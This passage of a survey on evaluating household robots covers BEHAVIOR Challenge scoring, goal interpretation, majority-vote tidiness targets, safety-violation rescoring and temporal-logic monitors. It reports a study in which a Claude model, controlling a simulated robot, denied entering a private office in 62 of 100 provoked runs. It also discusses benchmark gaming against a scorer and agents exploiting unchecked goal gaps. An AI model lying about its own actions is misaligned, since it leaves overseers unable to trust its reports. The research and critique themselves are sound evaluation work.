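The simulator also adds to the luck, because the same robot can succeed and fail from the same start. The updates to the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid teams from repeating an attempt and submitting the best result, and He and colleagues' data show how much that would distort the scores. When they pick the best result for each starting scene from all their past tests, which covered several versions of the system, Q rises from 0.613 to 0.891 and full completion from 40.9% to 79.5%. They take the higher figures as a sign of what their method could achieve if it were consistent, but the lower figures are the relevant ones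 for someone buying a robot.

Hidden scenes help check results that teams report themselves. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, reports a Q of 0.641 on the public scenes for a system called A²-MEAS. The entry under that system's name scored 0.498 on the hidden scenes. The two versions may have differed, so tuning on the public scenes may not explain the gap. The entry from He and colleagues showed no such drop.

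### Practising with feedback from the goal

The 2025 winners entered again and came ninth. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Q of 0.446 and full completion of 27.3% on the public scenes. The organisers did not run the entry on the hidden scenes. The team put most of their work into a learned policy built on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. On the 50 tasks from 2025, its Q was 0.371, up from 0.260 the year before. They trained it for longer, on more tasks and with several corrections, and cannot separate the effects of these changes.

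GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, replaced the learned policy on 14 tasks and controlled the robot by writing short programs. Its average Q on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

Before the evaluation, Astra practised each task in scenes that the evaluation did not use. It had the instruction, the goal definition, human demonstrations and notes from its practice on other tasks. It first listed the hard parts of the task, such as a grasp or a door. For each part, it saved the scene, made an attempt and checked in the simulator which goal conditions held. If it failed several times, it compared its movements with those in two or three demonstrations, changed what differed, restored the scene and tried again. When something worked, it wrote down the exact commands. Finally, it ran the whole task from a fresh start and wrote a procedure for later use.

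None of this changed the model's weights. Astra's conversation and notes held what it had learned, and each test episode began with a fresh copy of them. During the test, Astra could no longer save or restore the scene or see which conditions held. It had to judge from its cameras whether it had finished, and sometimes got stuck in a loop because a task looked complete but was not.

The practice carried over to new scenes to some extent. When Larchenko and colleagues moved Astra to a different layout and let it use only its notes, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded. This suggests it had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements, though 17 attempts is a small sample.

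The scores of 0.639 and 0.108 come from 14 tasks that Larchenko and colleagues chose. The learned policy was weak on all of them, and on each one either Astra had done better in trials or the policy scored close to zero. Astra would therefore not do six times as well on an average task. A test by the company SenseNova, which He and colleagues describe, covers all 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Using knowledge prepared from the demonstrations, Astra completed 37%, slightly less than the second-placed system's 41%.

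Astra is also slow and expensive. A typical episode took 0.63 hours, about 17 times longer than its events would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars. The learned policy can run 1,000 episodes for about $300.

### What is left to test when the goal is public

The contest's rules allow teams to use the BDDL definitions, and the final test uses the same ones. Only the robot's starting positions and the objects' starting states differ. So the contest measures whether a robot can reach a known goal from a new starting point.

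That is still a demanding test. Larchenko and colleagues' policy had a Q of 0.757 for cooking bacon in 2025, but it scored 0 in 2026. In seven of the ten new scenes, the bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm below its position in every demonstration. The lower shelf is probably only part of the explanation, since the policy also failed in the other three scenes.

The contest gives much weaker evidence that a robot understands its goal. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy receives neither the goal nor the instruction as input. Instead, it receives a learned code that identifies which of the 100 tasks to do. If the organisers changed a task's goal but kept its code, the policy would still do the old task.

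He and colleagues' system receives an instruction in words but also relies on knowing the list of tasks. Seventeen of the tasks begin in the same kitchen, where the first camera images look much alike. To stop the system from confusing them, He and colleagues divided all 100 tasks into 17 groups, so that no two tasks in a group start in the same room. They then trained a separate add-on for each group, which raised Q from 0.434 to 0.494. This is a sensible way to build a robot for 100 known tasks, but it does not help with tasks outside the list.

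Batra and colleagues' reason for holding some details back does not apply to BEHAVIOR, where the conditions are themselves the goal specification. It would be odd to withhold them from a robot that has to meet them. Publishing the goals does no harm if the benchmark tests whether a robot can carry out a chore that someone has already defined, but to test whether it can follow a new definition, the designer needs goals that the teams have not seen. The original benchmark's second definition of each activity could be used for this.

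Teams can see from a public goal which parts of the result nobody will check. Practice like Astra's adds to this problem because the agent gets feedback only on the listed conditions. It can learn that the sausages have to be on a tray without learning that the tray should not be on the floor. Larchenko and colleagues do not report that Astra exploited such gaps, but they did see it occasionally knock objects out of place. The Q-score does not count this unless the goal mentions the object, which is one reason other researchers have rescored the 2025 winners for safety.

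Someone writes the goal in advance, and the demonstrations only teach a robot how to reach it. They are recordings of people steering the simulated robot through each task, with 200 recordings per task. Larchenko and colleagues found that the people often kept moving the robot after all the conditions held. In 2025 they had trained a policy with these extra movements included, and it often stopped before finishing the task. In 2026 they used the written goal to find the moment of success in each recording and cut everything after it.

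Without the 20,000 recordings, the tasks would be much harder for robots to learn, but the scoring software would still give the same final state the same score. The record of Ana's shelves, by contrast, is needed to judge whether the robot put her pasta sauce in the right place.

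## Turning a vague request into a goal that can be checked

An ordinary request such as "tidy the kitchen" specifies no objects or positions, so someone has to supply them before a program can score the result. A person or a language model can translate the request into predicates, or the designer can ask many people where things go and use the most common answers. Both methods produce a fixed target, because S* is chosen before the test and is the same for every user.

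### Translating the request into predicates

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models on goal interpretation. Each model is given an instruction and a description of the room, and writes a list of conditions that should hold at the end. The instructions cover 100 BEHAVIOR activities and 26 kinds of task from VirtualHome, another household simulator. VirtualHome goals can also include actions that leave the room unchanged, such as touching the cat for "pet the cat".

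The scoring program compares the model's list with a reference goal. Suppose the reference for "tidy the kitchen" has four conditions: the plate is in the cupboard, the milk is in the fridge, the worktop is clean and the sponge is beside the sink. A model lists the first three and adds "the fridge is open", "the cupboard is open" and "the cloth is wet".

- Precision is the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference, here 3/6 = 0.5.
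- Recall is the share of the reference conditions that the model found, here 3/4 = 0.75.

The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

The three extra conditions illustrate a common mistake in which models list states that the robot only passes through on its way to the goal. For a VirtualHome task called "Drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer in the goal. If a benchmark used that goal, a robot that closed the freezer would lose credit.

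Models also leave out things that people rarely mention. For "serving a meal", the reference has the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table, but the models put the chicken straight on the table. This is a real mistake, because a robot that followed the goal literally would make a mess. "Cleaning sneakers" is less clear. Every model omitted the condition that the shoes end up on the floor, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the same habit. But plenty of people would put clean shoes on a rack, so a model that omits the floor may have interpreted the request correctly and only failed to match what the reference's writer had in mind.

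Scoring the original BEHAVIOR's two definitions of each activity against each other would give a human baseline, which would help separate these two kinds of error. If two people's definitions matched no better than a model's definition matches a person's, further gains in F1 would mean little.

Goal interpretation was also part of a 2025 contest with 58 teams, which Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*. The contest used a hidden test set, so its F1 scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2024:

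| | BEHAVIOR | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2024 | 82.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 42.7% (o1-preview) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, with no special preparation | 85.4% | 37.8% |
| AxisTilted2, the winning team in 2025 | 99.6% | 65.4% |

The VirtualHome scores are low mainly because the models list too many conditions. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 69.6% of the reference conditions, but only 21.7% of the conditions it listed were in the reference. Newer models would probably do better, although no model can reliably guess an author's arbitrary choices from an instruction as short as "work".

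AxisTilted2 reached 99.6% by learning how the benchmark scores answers. A large model drafted an answer, the contest's scoring program listed the mistakes, and the model revised its draft, up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. Bao and colleagues attribute the win to the models learning the evaluator's implicit criteria. This is a legitimate way to win, but it is weak evidence that the models would understand a request from a new household.

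Another team, CtrlAct, found that many errors came from the wording of the instructions. "Wash clothes", for example, might mean that the clothes must end up clean, or only that some washing must take place. The team added rules for such verbs to its prompt. A rule like this can settle what "wash" means in a benchmark, but a user who wants a clean shirt may mean something else by it.

A model can also get a good F1 score when many of its goals are unusable. BEHAVIOR goals in the 2024 test have 6.7 conditions on average. A model that finds each condition with a probability of 84%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall, would find all of them in about a third of tasks if its misses were independent. Misses probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make the actual share higher. But a single wrong condition can make a robot fail even if it did the job properly, so anyone using generated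 goals needs to know how many are entirely right.

### Writing scoring programs in bulk

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) measured this for a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks that a robot and a human partner do together. People could not write a scoring program for every task, so a language model wrote most of the programs.

Each program lists predicates about particular objects, specifies when to check them, and adds constraints that connect them. If the request is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and carry them to the dining table, the program must accept any two cups, require the same two throughout, and allow them to leave the kitchen again. BDDL, BEHAVIOR's goal language, cannot express conditions that change over time, so the team built its own system.

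About 50% of the programs the model wrote unaided were correct. The team then corrected the programs for 1,000 tasks by hand. The other tasks were adaptations of these 1,000 to new homes, so the team could give the model the corrected program for the original task when it wrote the new one. Accuracy rose to 92%.

Those figures come from manual inspection. For the final collection, the team sampled 100 episodes of each of four task types. About 8% of the scoring programs were wrong, and so were 10% of the instructions. An instruction was wrong if, for example, it mentioned a washing machine in a home without one. At least one of these faults appeared in 17% of episodes. Programs were wrong most often, at 15%, in tasks about how objects are positioned relative to each other.

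Some mistakes were slips, such as checking whether a kettle was on when the instruction was to fill it. Others made the goal too narrow. For "Move the electronic cable to the bedroom", the model wrote a program that accepted the cable only on the bed. Chang and colleagues note that the model tends to produce one solution when the request allows many. This replaces S* with a single member of S*, making the goal stricter than the request.

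The team also had people attempt the tasks in the simulator, and removed any task that nobody could complete in six tries. This catches impossible goals and some that are too narrow. It cannot catch a program that is too lenient, because a person who does the job properly will still pass. Reading the programs is a better way to find lenient ones, and the team made this easier by drawing each program as a diagram of rooms and arrows. In a study with 22 people, checking the diagrams was 2.6 times faster than checking text, and somewhat more accurate.

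People checked every episode in the validation and test sets, so the faults should mostly affect training. In the simulator, people completed 93% of tasks, while a language-model planner relying on its own perception and learned skills completed 30%. Faulty goals therefore cannot explain most of the planner's failures.

Half of the PARTNR instructions in one sample open with a general aim and then give the details, as in "Let's tidy up the family room. The toys go in the toy box." Inspectors count an instruction as faulty if the details are missing. Their example is "Set the table for dinner", which doesn't specify how many places to set, at which table or with what cutlery. They call this "unresolvable ambiguity" because the answer depends on the person who asked. Excluding such requests is sensible in a test of teamwork, but it removes the cases where a robot would have to find out what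 someone wants.

### Using the most common answer

The *Housekeep* benchmark (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) leaves the request vague. A simulated robot enters an untidy home without instructions and must work out which objects are out of place and put them where most people would.

To determine where household objects belong, the benchmark uses judgments from 372 people recruited online, who spent 1,633 hours on the task. It has 1,799 objects, from salt shakers to board games, in 268 categories. For each category in each of 17 types of room, ten people sorted the room's furniture and surfaces into three groups: places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it might lie in an untidy one, and places where it would hardly ever be. They also ranked the places in the first two groups.

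A place counts as correct if more than half of the annotators put it in the first group. An object can therefore have several correct places, or none in a given room. Each episode contains seven to ten objects, and three to five of them start in places that most annotators considered untidy.

Agreement between the annotators was modest. Kant and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Even without the two of the ten annotators who agreed least with the rest, kappa was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, conventionally called fair to moderate, for about 90% of object categories. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which can go in a cabinet, on a shelf, on the counter or in the fridge. A pantry benchmark would therefore involve one of the categories on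 which people differ most.

The benchmark also has a soft score, which gives each placement the share of annotators who called it correct. A hypothetical robot that knew all the annotators' answers and could see the whole home would place 100% of objects correctly by majority rule, but its soft score would be only 0.65. On average, about a third of annotators had not called its placements correct.

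The actual robot did far worse. It ranked possible places using a small language model trained on part of the annotators' answers. It put 30% of objects in a correct place when their categories had appeared in training, and 23% when they had not. It got every object right in about 1% of episodes. Part of the difficulty was finding things. Giving the robot a complete map of the home raised its score on familiar objects from 30% to 44%. Giving it the annotators' answers instead, while it still had to explore, raised the score to 64%.

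### Giving credit for a second choice

Under a simple majority rule, a place that 40% of people favour counts the same as one that nobody would choose. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement*, keep more of the annotators' answers by combining their votes into a ranked list. Their benchmark has eight simulated homes with 188 pieces of furniture that can hold things. Annotators steered a robot through each home and named one to five suitable places for each new object.

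The robot also produces a ranked list, and the benchmark compares the two using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines. Each place has a value, and the value counts for less the further down the robot's list the place appears. For the first k places,

DCG = Σ valueᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to k

NDCG divides this by the DCG of the best possible list, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

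Suppose the annotators rank the cupboard as the best place for a jar of jam, then the fridge, then the worktop, and the designer values these at 3, 2 and 1. Any other place is worth 0. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2.

| | First | Second | Third | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list | cupboard (3) | fridge (2) | worktop (1) | 4.76 | 1.00 |
| Robot A | fridge (2) | cupboard (3) | sofa (0) | 3.89 | 0.82 |
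| Robot B | sofa (0) | cupboard (3) | fridge (2) | 2.89 | 0.61 |

Robot A loses little for swapping two sensible places. Robot B still scores 0.61, although it would put the jam on the sofa if it acted on its first choice. The score for the first choice alone is more informative for a robot that has to put the jar down somewhere. That score is 0.67 for Robot A and 0 for Robot B.

The team's system scored 0.648 on first choices, compared with 0.265 for Housekeep's method and 0.181 for choosing at random. Their system uses GPT-4V, a much larger model than Housekeep's, and also considers what each piece of furniture seems to be for, based on what is on and around it. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the better model from the effect of looking at the room.

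Designers can also check whether a room is tidy without a list of correct places. Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *TIDEE*, built a robot that tidies rooms in the AI2-THOR simulator. They showed people two placements of the same object and asked which was more plausible. They considered distance to the object's original position a poor measure because most objects have several plausible places.

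The judges preferred TIDEE's placement to the untidy one 92% of the time. They preferred it to the position chosen by the simulator's designers 34% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. They preferred TIDEE's placement only 54.3% of the time when the alternative came from a simple program that puts each object in the most common place for its category. Human judges can accept places that nobody listed in advance, but a team with a new robot has to hire judges again.

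### The majority's pantry

Suppose that in the pantry example, 60% of annotators group food by meal, like Ana, and 40% by container, like Ben. Each annotator accepts only the shelf that their own grouping gives for each item. The majority then wants the bread on the upper shelf and the pasta sauce on the lower one, so by the majority's standard, two of the six items in Ben's own pantry are in the wrong place.

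| | Share correct by majority | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's pantry | 6/6 = 1.00 | (4 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.87 |
| Ben's pantry | 4/6 = 0.67 | (4 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.80 |
| Bread and sauce both on the upper shelf | 5/6 = 0.83 | (4 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.83 |

The soft score penalizes Ben's pantry less, but the mixed pantry in the third row still scores higher than his on both measures because both evaluate one item at a time.

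The majority's target can even be a pantry that nobody has. Suppose a third of people arrange their food like Ana, a third like Ben, and a third like Dan, who keeps the bread, pasta and sauce he eats every day on the upper shelf and the rest below. Two of the three groups want the bread on the upper shelf, and the same is true of the sauce, the peanut butter and the jam. The majority wants the pasta and rice below, which gives the third pantry in the table.

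Kant and colleagues told their annotators that preferences might vary and that the aim was to capture this diversity. The rankings and the soft score preserve some of it, but the majority rule discards it.

There is a good case for using the majority's arrangement when a robot is new to a home and knows nothing about the people who live there. If 60% of households are like Ana's and 40% like Ben's, copying Ana's arrangement gets the whole pantry right in 60% of homes, and no other fixed choice does better. The soft score also has a natural meaning here, as the share of items that a randomly chosen user would expect to find where the robot put them. It is 0.87 for Ana's arrangement and 0.80 for Ben's. The robot doesn't need to learn anything about the user to place the four items on which Ana and Ben agree.

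A default is also easy to change if the robot can learn from corrections. TIDEE initially estimated an 8% to 12% chance that each of three alarm clocks on desks was out of place. After a little extra training on a sentence describing a clock on a desk, labelled as out of place, its estimates rose to between 62% and 76%.

So the shared default is the best place to start, but a poor target once the robot has any evidence about its user. Ben's bread may already be on the lower shelf when the robot arrives. The robot could take this as a sign of how he likes his pantry arranged, or ask him. But if the target is based on what the majority prefers, the bread is in the wrong place, and a robot that moves it scores higher than one that has learned Ben's preference and leaves it there.

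## Checking what a goal on the final state leaves out

Suppose a designer has recorded exactly how Ben likes his pantry, and a robot puts all six items on the right shelves. While doing so, it cracks a floor tile with the jar of pasta sauce, pushes a vase to the edge of the worktop, and picks up the bread with a gripper that has just held raw chicken. The robot still scores 1.0, because all six conditions hold at the end.

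The cracked tile and the displaced vase are side effects, changes to the environment that the goal did not specify. An inspector could find both afterwards. Contamination from the chicken is harder to detect, because bread handled with an unwashed gripper looks the same as bread handled with a clean one.

It would be hard for the designer to list everything the robot should avoid. The pantry goal has six conditions, but a kitchen may contain hundreds of other objects, and each can move, break, spill or get dirty. A rule against changing anything else would be too strict, since the shopping bag has to end up empty and the robot may need to shift a jar to reach the shelf. The designer would also have to think of unwelcome ways of working, such as slamming doors or taking a short cut through a bedroom at night.

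### Rescoring the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners

In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured some of these omissions for the top two entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, from the teams Robot Learning Collective and Comet. They reran both systems on 20 of the 50 tasks, choosing moderately difficult ones in which the robot also has to deal with objects other than its targets.

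They define a violation by its consequences, such as damage to an object, disruption of the room or a risk to people. Contact alone does not count, because a robot that takes something off a bed may well touch the mattress. In practice, they check a few things that the simulator can measure. A kettle, mug or bottle must end up within 30° of its original orientation. The robot must not drop or mishandle cooked food or any object that is electrical, fragile or full.

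The adjusted score, sQ, starts from BEHAVIOR's Q-score and removes the credit for any goal condition whose object the robot mistreated. If a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops one of them and leaves the door open, Q is 3/4 and sQ is 2/4.

| | Q | sQ | Violations per attempt, target objects | Violations per attempt, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 0.256 | 0.239 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
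| Comet | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The scores fall by about 7% and 10%. Both scores come from the same runs, so the simulator's randomness cannot explain the difference. (The paper also mentions a drop of up to 35%, but this seems to be the share of tasks on which a score fell, 7 of 20.)

The drops in score are small partly because a robot can only lose credit it has earned. When cooking bacon, Comet's robot committed 4.8 violations per attempt, yet Q and sQ were both 0.057. It put more objects in place when rearranging the kitchen, and its score on that task fell from 0.200 to 0.050. The gap could therefore widen as robots get better at meeting the goal conditions, unless they also learn to handle things more carefully.

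### Successful runs that break a rule

Two other projects checked many more robots, using two existing simulated benchmarks. In LIBERO, a robot arm works at a table, and in RoboCasa-365, a robot does kitchen tasks.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote rules in eight categories, including collisions, unstable grasps, contamination and reaching into half-open drawers. They ran five models on all 50 RoboCasa-365 tasks, 50 times per task. Depending on the model, 29–42% of runs, including some successful ones, broke at least one rule. On LIBERO, the range across seven models was 3–27%.

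A robot that barely moves will break few rules, so Huang and colleagues also divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. Each release of an object, for example, is one occasion on which the robot could drop it badly. By this measure, failed runs were 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones. In plating and serving food, however, successful runs had more violations per occasion (about 0.10) than runs overall (0.06). Some robots evidently completed these tasks by making bad contact.

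Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, tested 24 models and left the tasks and success conditions of both benchmarks unchanged. On LIBERO, the fifteen models that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke a rule in 18–28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of the successful runs broke one. Here are three of the nine models they ran on RoboCasa-365:

| | Successful | Successful, but broke a rule | Successful without a violation | All runs without a violation |
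|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 44.1% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 24.0% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 50.1% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine but came sixth in the last column, which Fan and colleagues treat as the safety score. Harmless failures also raise that score. A household that wants the job done without a violation would look at the second-to-last column, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 still ranks first.

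How alarming these figures are depends on what counts as a violation. Fan and colleagues count moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, while Rasouli and colleagues allow 10 cm. Few people would call it unsafe to nudge a salt shaker by a centimetre. Other limits are a contact force of 200 N, roughly the weight of a 20 kg suitcase, and a tilt of 15° for an object the robot is carrying. The models' ranking changed fairly little when Fan and colleagues made the limits moderately stricter or looser, so the rankings deserve more trust than the percentages.

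A further test used a real arm, the SO-101, on two of the eight families of rules, with people labelling the videos. Four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. The problem therefore also occurs outside simulators, but with so few runs the true rate could be anything from about 6% to a third.

In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every model broke a rule. In three other tasks across the two benchmarks, even the model with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs. Fan and colleagues argue that such cases may need to be fixed in the task specification. The success conditions don't limit force or the disturbance of other objects, and the models were trained to reproduce movements, so nothing penalized bumping into things.

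This explanation is plausible, but the task may also be impossible without the contact, in which case the rule is wrong for that task. Having a careful person steer the same robot could help settle which is true. If they can empty the drawer without a violation, the rule is fair and the models need to improve.

### Telling the robot to be careful

It would be convenient if a designer could just add "and be careful" to the instruction. Huang and colleagues tried this with a version of GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA:

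| Instruction | Success | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Task and a short safety warning | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Task and a long list of safety rules | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long list removed most of the successes and few of the violations. The model had probably seen nothing like it in training, and the extra text seems mainly to have stopped it from doing the job. (These runs took place in kitchens that the model had not seen in training, so the violation rates are not comparable with the 29–42% above.)

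General language models understand a warning much better, but they don't necessarily have the skill to act on it. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid simulation, the dishwasher task counted as a success if the dish rested in the rack and the robot had let go. A separate experiment used a breakable dish. According to Laurente-Ticong, seven of the nine models broke it at least once despite being told that it was fragile, including the overall winner, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a weak measure because it depends on how many attempts each model had. But the models also struggled with ordinary dishes, getting only five into the rack in 90 attempts, so clumsiness is a more likely explanation for the breakages than a failure to understand "fragile".

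Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar gap between what Claude models say in text and what they do when controlling a simulated robot. All their scenarios were designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs of one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A visit to an office may leave no trace in the final state, and a benchmark evaluator cannot safely rely on the robot's own account to detect it.

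### Adding conditions on the final state

The most direct remedy is to add more conditions. Artificial Analysis does this for tasks with liquids. To make pour-over coffee, the robot must get at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spill at most 5%. To water the plants, it must give every pot at least 60 ml and spill at most 20%. These limits are easy to measure and don't prescribe how the robot pours.

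For solid objects, the designer can require that everything outside the task stay roughly where it was, as the "do no harm" test does. This works for lasting changes. In Fan and colleagues' LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 runs, an object that a robot had pushed aside typically stayed displaced for more than 40 control steps, so a check at the end has a good chance of finding it. But excessive forces typically lasted one step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365, so a check at the end would miss them unless something broke or moved.

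Rasouli and colleagues' second score, seQ, adds the condition that each supporting object, such as a table or a chopping board, must not fall or move more than 10 cm. As in the hors d'oeuvres task, this gives a robot credit for doing nothing. When Robot Learning Collective's robot cooked cabbage, it met none of the original goal conditions and averaged 1.5 supporting-object violations per attempt, but it still had a seQ of 0.389. A robot that never moved would have scored at least 0.556.

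The team's average seQ was 0.356, well above its average Q of 0.256, although seQ is supposed to be the stricter measure. seQ should instead be compared with the score the robot would have had if it had left every supporting object alone, which was 0.395. Comet's seQ was 0.304, compared with 0.338 if it had left those objects alone. It would be simpler to report the violations separately from the average.

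Longer lists also cover only what the designer thought of. Rasouli and colleagues check only objects named in the task's definition, partly to keep the computation manageable. A vase that the definition omits can fall without affecting the score.

### Rules for the whole run

To catch the gripper that has touched raw chicken, the evaluator has to look at the order of events. Huang and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary true-or-false conditions. "Always" means that a condition holds at every step, "eventually" that it holds at some step, and "A until B" that A keeps holding until B becomes true. One of their rules forbids touching clean things after raw food until the robot has sanitised its gripper. For a single piece of chicken and a single bowl, it could look like this:

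always (touches chicken → (not touches bowl until washes gripper))

The arrow means "if … then". A program checks the rule with a small monitor that is always in one of three conditions. It starts as "clear", switches to "waiting" when the gripper touches the chicken, and returns to "clear" when the robot washes the gripper. If the gripper touches the bowl while the monitor is waiting, the monitor switches to "broken". Here are two robots that do the same three things in a different order:

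| Step | Robot A | Monitor | Robot B | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | puts the chicken in the pan | waiting | puts the chicken in the pan | waiting |
| 2 | carries the bowl to the table | broken | washes its gripper | clear |
| 3 | washes its gripper | broken | carries the bowl to the table | clear |

Both end with the chicken in the pan, the bowl on the table and a clean gripper, so a test of these facts alone cannot distinguish them, but the monitor can. "Until" normally requires the second event to happen, so a robot that touches the chicken and never washes breaks the rule even if it stays away from the bowl. A designer who accepts this behavior needs a weaker form of "until".

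After the first violation, a basic monitor stays in the "broken" state for the rest of the run, so it cannot distinguish one violation from ten. Huang and colleagues therefore reset their monitor once the robot recovers, which lets them count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

Fan and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a related logic that works with measurements. For a rule such as "the contact force is always at most 200 N", it gives the margin as well as whether the rule was met. If the force peaks at 260 N, the margin is −60 N. To compare different rules, Fan and colleagues convert the size of a violation to a scale from 0 to 1, which for force reaches 1 at 400 N. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 300 N scores 0.5, though both count equally as violations. The scale does not measure harm, since 400 N against a solid counter may do less damage than 50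 N against a wine glass.

Rules that apply throughout the run catch far more problems than a check at the end, and they take less work to write than one might expect. Huang and colleagues attach rules to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of to particular objects. Their catalogue links 60 properties to 262 kinds of object and fixture, so the contamination rule can cover a new kind of raw meat without being rewritten. But somebody still has to think of the properties and the rules, and a catalogue of kitchen hazards doesn't help a person who dislikes having the robot in the bedroom.

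A robot should normally keep a bottle upright, but it has to tilt one to put it in a wine rack. Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt rule for the whole run in tasks like this, so if the task also involves carrying another object across the room, the robot can tilt that object freely.

A percentage of "unsafe" runs means little without the rules used to judge them, because two sets of rules can give quite different results even in the same simulator. Between 47% and 59% of all runs on RoboCasa-365 broke one of Fan and colleagues' rules, compared with 29–42% for Huang and colleagues. Some of the difference is due to the two teams' different selections of tasks and models.

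Both sets of rules depend on exact positions and contacts that the simulator supplies. In a real kitchen, a monitor would have to infer from cameras and force sensors whether the gripper touched the chicken, and it would sometimes be wrong.

The rules can also help train robots. Fan and colleagues formed 607 pairs of successful runs from 1,600 LIBERO runs by π0.5. The runs in each pair had the same starting point, but only one broke a rule. They trained the model to prefer the safer run in each pair. Averaged over three rounds of training, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test used new starting positions but the same rules, so it doesn't show whether the robot became gentler in ways the rules don't cover.

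### Reading wishes off the room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for unstated preferences in the current state of the home. They argue that designers forget to mention many preferences because the home already satisfies them, and that it satisfies them because people have been acting on them. For example, if a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy hall, somebody has probably been walking around it.

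Suppose a robot has to carry Ana's shopping through the hall, and the vase stands on the shortest route. The robot can reason as follows:

1. It observes the starting state, s₀, in which the vase is intact.
2. It considers different things that Ana might want. To keep the example small, either she cares about the vase or she doesn't.
3. For each possibility, it works out how she would probably have behaved before the robot arrived. It assumes that people usually do what serves their wishes, with some mistakes. Say that an indifferent Ana would walk straight through the vase on half of her trips, while an Ana who cares would avoid it on 95% of them.
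4. It calculates how likely each behaviour was to leave the room as it is now. After five trips, the vase would survive with a probability of 0.5⁵ = 0.03 if Ana were indifferent, and 0.95⁵ = 0.77 if she cared.
5. It compares the two. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares is now 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.03) = 0.96.
6. It adds this inferred wish to the task it was given, and takes the longer route.

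The actual method considers many possible sets of wishes, each written as a list of weights, θ, on features of the room such as the number of broken vases. It also has to add up every history that could have led to the present state:

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

In small simulated grid worlds, the method inferred that the robot should not break a vase that stood in the person's way. It failed to infer this when the vase stood somewhere the person had no reason to go. In the calculation, if Ana never walks where the vase stands, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so the probability that she cares stays at 0.5. A shorter history also provides less evidence, so after only one trip through the hall, the probability would be 0.66 instead of 0.96.

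The method requires the robot to know how the world responds to actions, which features could matter, and roughly how long the person has been active. This information is easy to supply in a grid world but hard in a home. The method also assumes that the person has mostly managed to arrange things as they want. A dirty cup that has been on Ana's sofa since Tuesday may mean only that she was tired, and when Ana and Ben share a kitchen, its state may reflect a compromise that neither of them likes. Many wishes also leave no trace. An undisturbed office, for example, looks the same whether Ana forbids visitors or never has any.

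Benchmarks face a further obstacle because software creates most of their starting scenes, as in BEHAVIOR and AI2-THOR. A vase in such a scene is intact only because the software put an intact vase there. A robot that treated the layout as evidence of someone's wishes would be learning how the software generates scenes.

A fair test would need a room that somebody has lived in. A designer could give a simulated person definite wishes, let them use the room for a while, and then bring in the robot. The designer would also have to score the robot against those wishes. An evaluator can check conditions on the final state and rules on the run, whereas inferring wishes from the room only improves the robot's guess. If the score covers only the shopping, a robot that takes the long way round the vase scores no higher than one that breaks it.

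The same reasoning can also suggest what a robot should do. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, a person had been picking apples and putting them in a basket. A robot with no stated task inferred from the apples in the basket that the person wanted apples collected, and carried more there. Ana's partly filled pantry is similar evidence of where she would put a new jar of pasta sauce.

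## Learning where things go from a person's earlier arrangements

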